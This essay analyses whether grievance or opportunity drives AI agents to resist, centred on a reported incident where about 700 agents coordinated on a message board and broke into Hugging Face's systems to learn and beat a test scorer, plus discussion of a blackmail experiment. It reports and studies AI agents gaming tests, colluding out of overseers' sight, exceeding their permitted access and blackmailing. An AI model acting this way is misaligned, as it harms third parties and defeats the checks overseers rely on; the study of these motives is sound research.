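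In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI calls "highly persistent". This was resistance under the definition used here because the agents often wrote that they didn't have permission for the attack, although nobody was trying to shut them down.

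In an early account, the news site The Decoder reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. After reading the records, METR concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several tags. None of the seven tags concerned resentment, unfair treatment or fear of replacement.

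This is fairly strong evidence that grievance did not drive the attack. The agents wrote at length about why they were joining, and OpenAI tries not to train on such reasoning, so they had less reason to learn to hide complaints. But GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the tags, and METR had no time to check them in detail. Copies of that model had also taken part in the incident, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. The sample also included only agents that joined, so it cannot show how common the same motives were among agents that did not, a weakness Lyall also saw in interviews with rebels.

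Treatment did matter if it includes the tasks that developers set. The test's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible to complete in the intended way. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks, and METR thinks that an impossible task drives an agent to search widely for a way round it. By the earlier calculation, such an agent gains almost nothing by complying, so even a small chance of success makes cheating worthwhile. The agent is more like a labourer who rebels because his farm has failed than one who rebels because he hates the government.

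The records contain other signs of the same reasoning. Agents recruited volunteers for experiments that might ruin the volunteer's own attempt, and they looked for ones with little working time left. Several that accepted noted that they had probably already failed, and one wrote that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another dropped a risky experiment because the likely damage to its own task outweighed what the group would learn.

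METR did not notice the free-riding that holds back most human rebellions. Agents freely shared their findings, even when this did nothing for their own tasks, and wrote of helping "peers" and "the collective". Salib and Goldstein had suggested that copies with identical goals might act as one. These agents came close to that, although they had different tasks and sometimes quarrelled. One researcher suggested a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in some situations.

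Opportunity increased abruptly during the incident, when one of the agents on the message board confirmed that it had a way in. Participation in the attack among agents on the board then rose quickly from about 20% to more than 90%. Their tasks had not changed, so most of the rise probably came from the better chance of success. But the news also brought many messages urging agents to join and assigning them work, so this was not a clean test of opportunity. The rise also doesn't show that opportunity alone is sufficient, because tens of thousands of agents were running and most never appeared on the board.

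Stricter checking could have made the incident better or worse. The agents had worked out early on how to produce answers that would have passed, but they believed the scorer would read their records and reject answers they had not reached in the intended way. Much of their later effort, including the attack, went into defeating this check, which OpenAI had not set up. Like harsh but incomplete repression, a check that agents believe in but think they can beat may lead to worse conduct than no check at all.

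Other incidents suggest similar motives. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped from restricted environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the motives behind the worst ones. It also wants those researchers to examine how training and deployment produced the motives, which was outside the scope of its own Hugging Face investigation. Without access to the main model involved, METR's staff could read what the agents had done but could not rerun the case with solvable tasks, fewer agents or better isolation.

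### Separating treatment from opportunity

To separate the effects of grievance and opportunity, an experimenter would have to vary both, treating a model well or badly while also changing how closely it is monitored and how many obstacles it faces. In the earlier calculation, better treatment changed the decision of a system with a 20% chance of success but not that of one with a 2% or 60% chance. Most existing tests in effect give the model a high chance, so they could find that treatment makes no difference even if it matters when the chance is lower. Real models behave less consistently than the calculation assumes, but if treatment mattered most at moderate chances of success, that would support the incentive explanation.

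The grievance explanation, by contrast, predicts that models will resist even when they gain nothing from it. The blackmail scenario could be changed so that the supervisor has already carried out the replacement and nobody can reverse it. A threat would then be useless, and revealing the affair would be revenge. If models revealed it more often after an unfair decision than after a fair one, with the same access and the same secret, incentives could not easily explain the difference.

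These experiments all depend on the model treating the situation as real. Hall and colleagues saw clear signs in some models' writing that the models had recognised the experiment, and they accept that the models may have been playing a role learned from human writing about work. A model that reads about an affair, a deadline and a threatened assistant may produce blackmail because stories with those elements usually include it.

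Role-play is a stronger reason to doubt conclusions about a model's motives than to dismiss concern about its behaviour. A model that plays a resentful worker while handling real insurance claims can still reject them unfairly. But experimenters testing whether bad treatment causes resistance may learn only how badly treated people behave in the model's training text. They can reduce this problem by using ordinary office tasks, leaving out dramatic cues and hiding the unfairness in details that only a model keeping track of its own position would use.

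Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a test, and their attempts to beat the test's scorer led them to break into a real company's systems.
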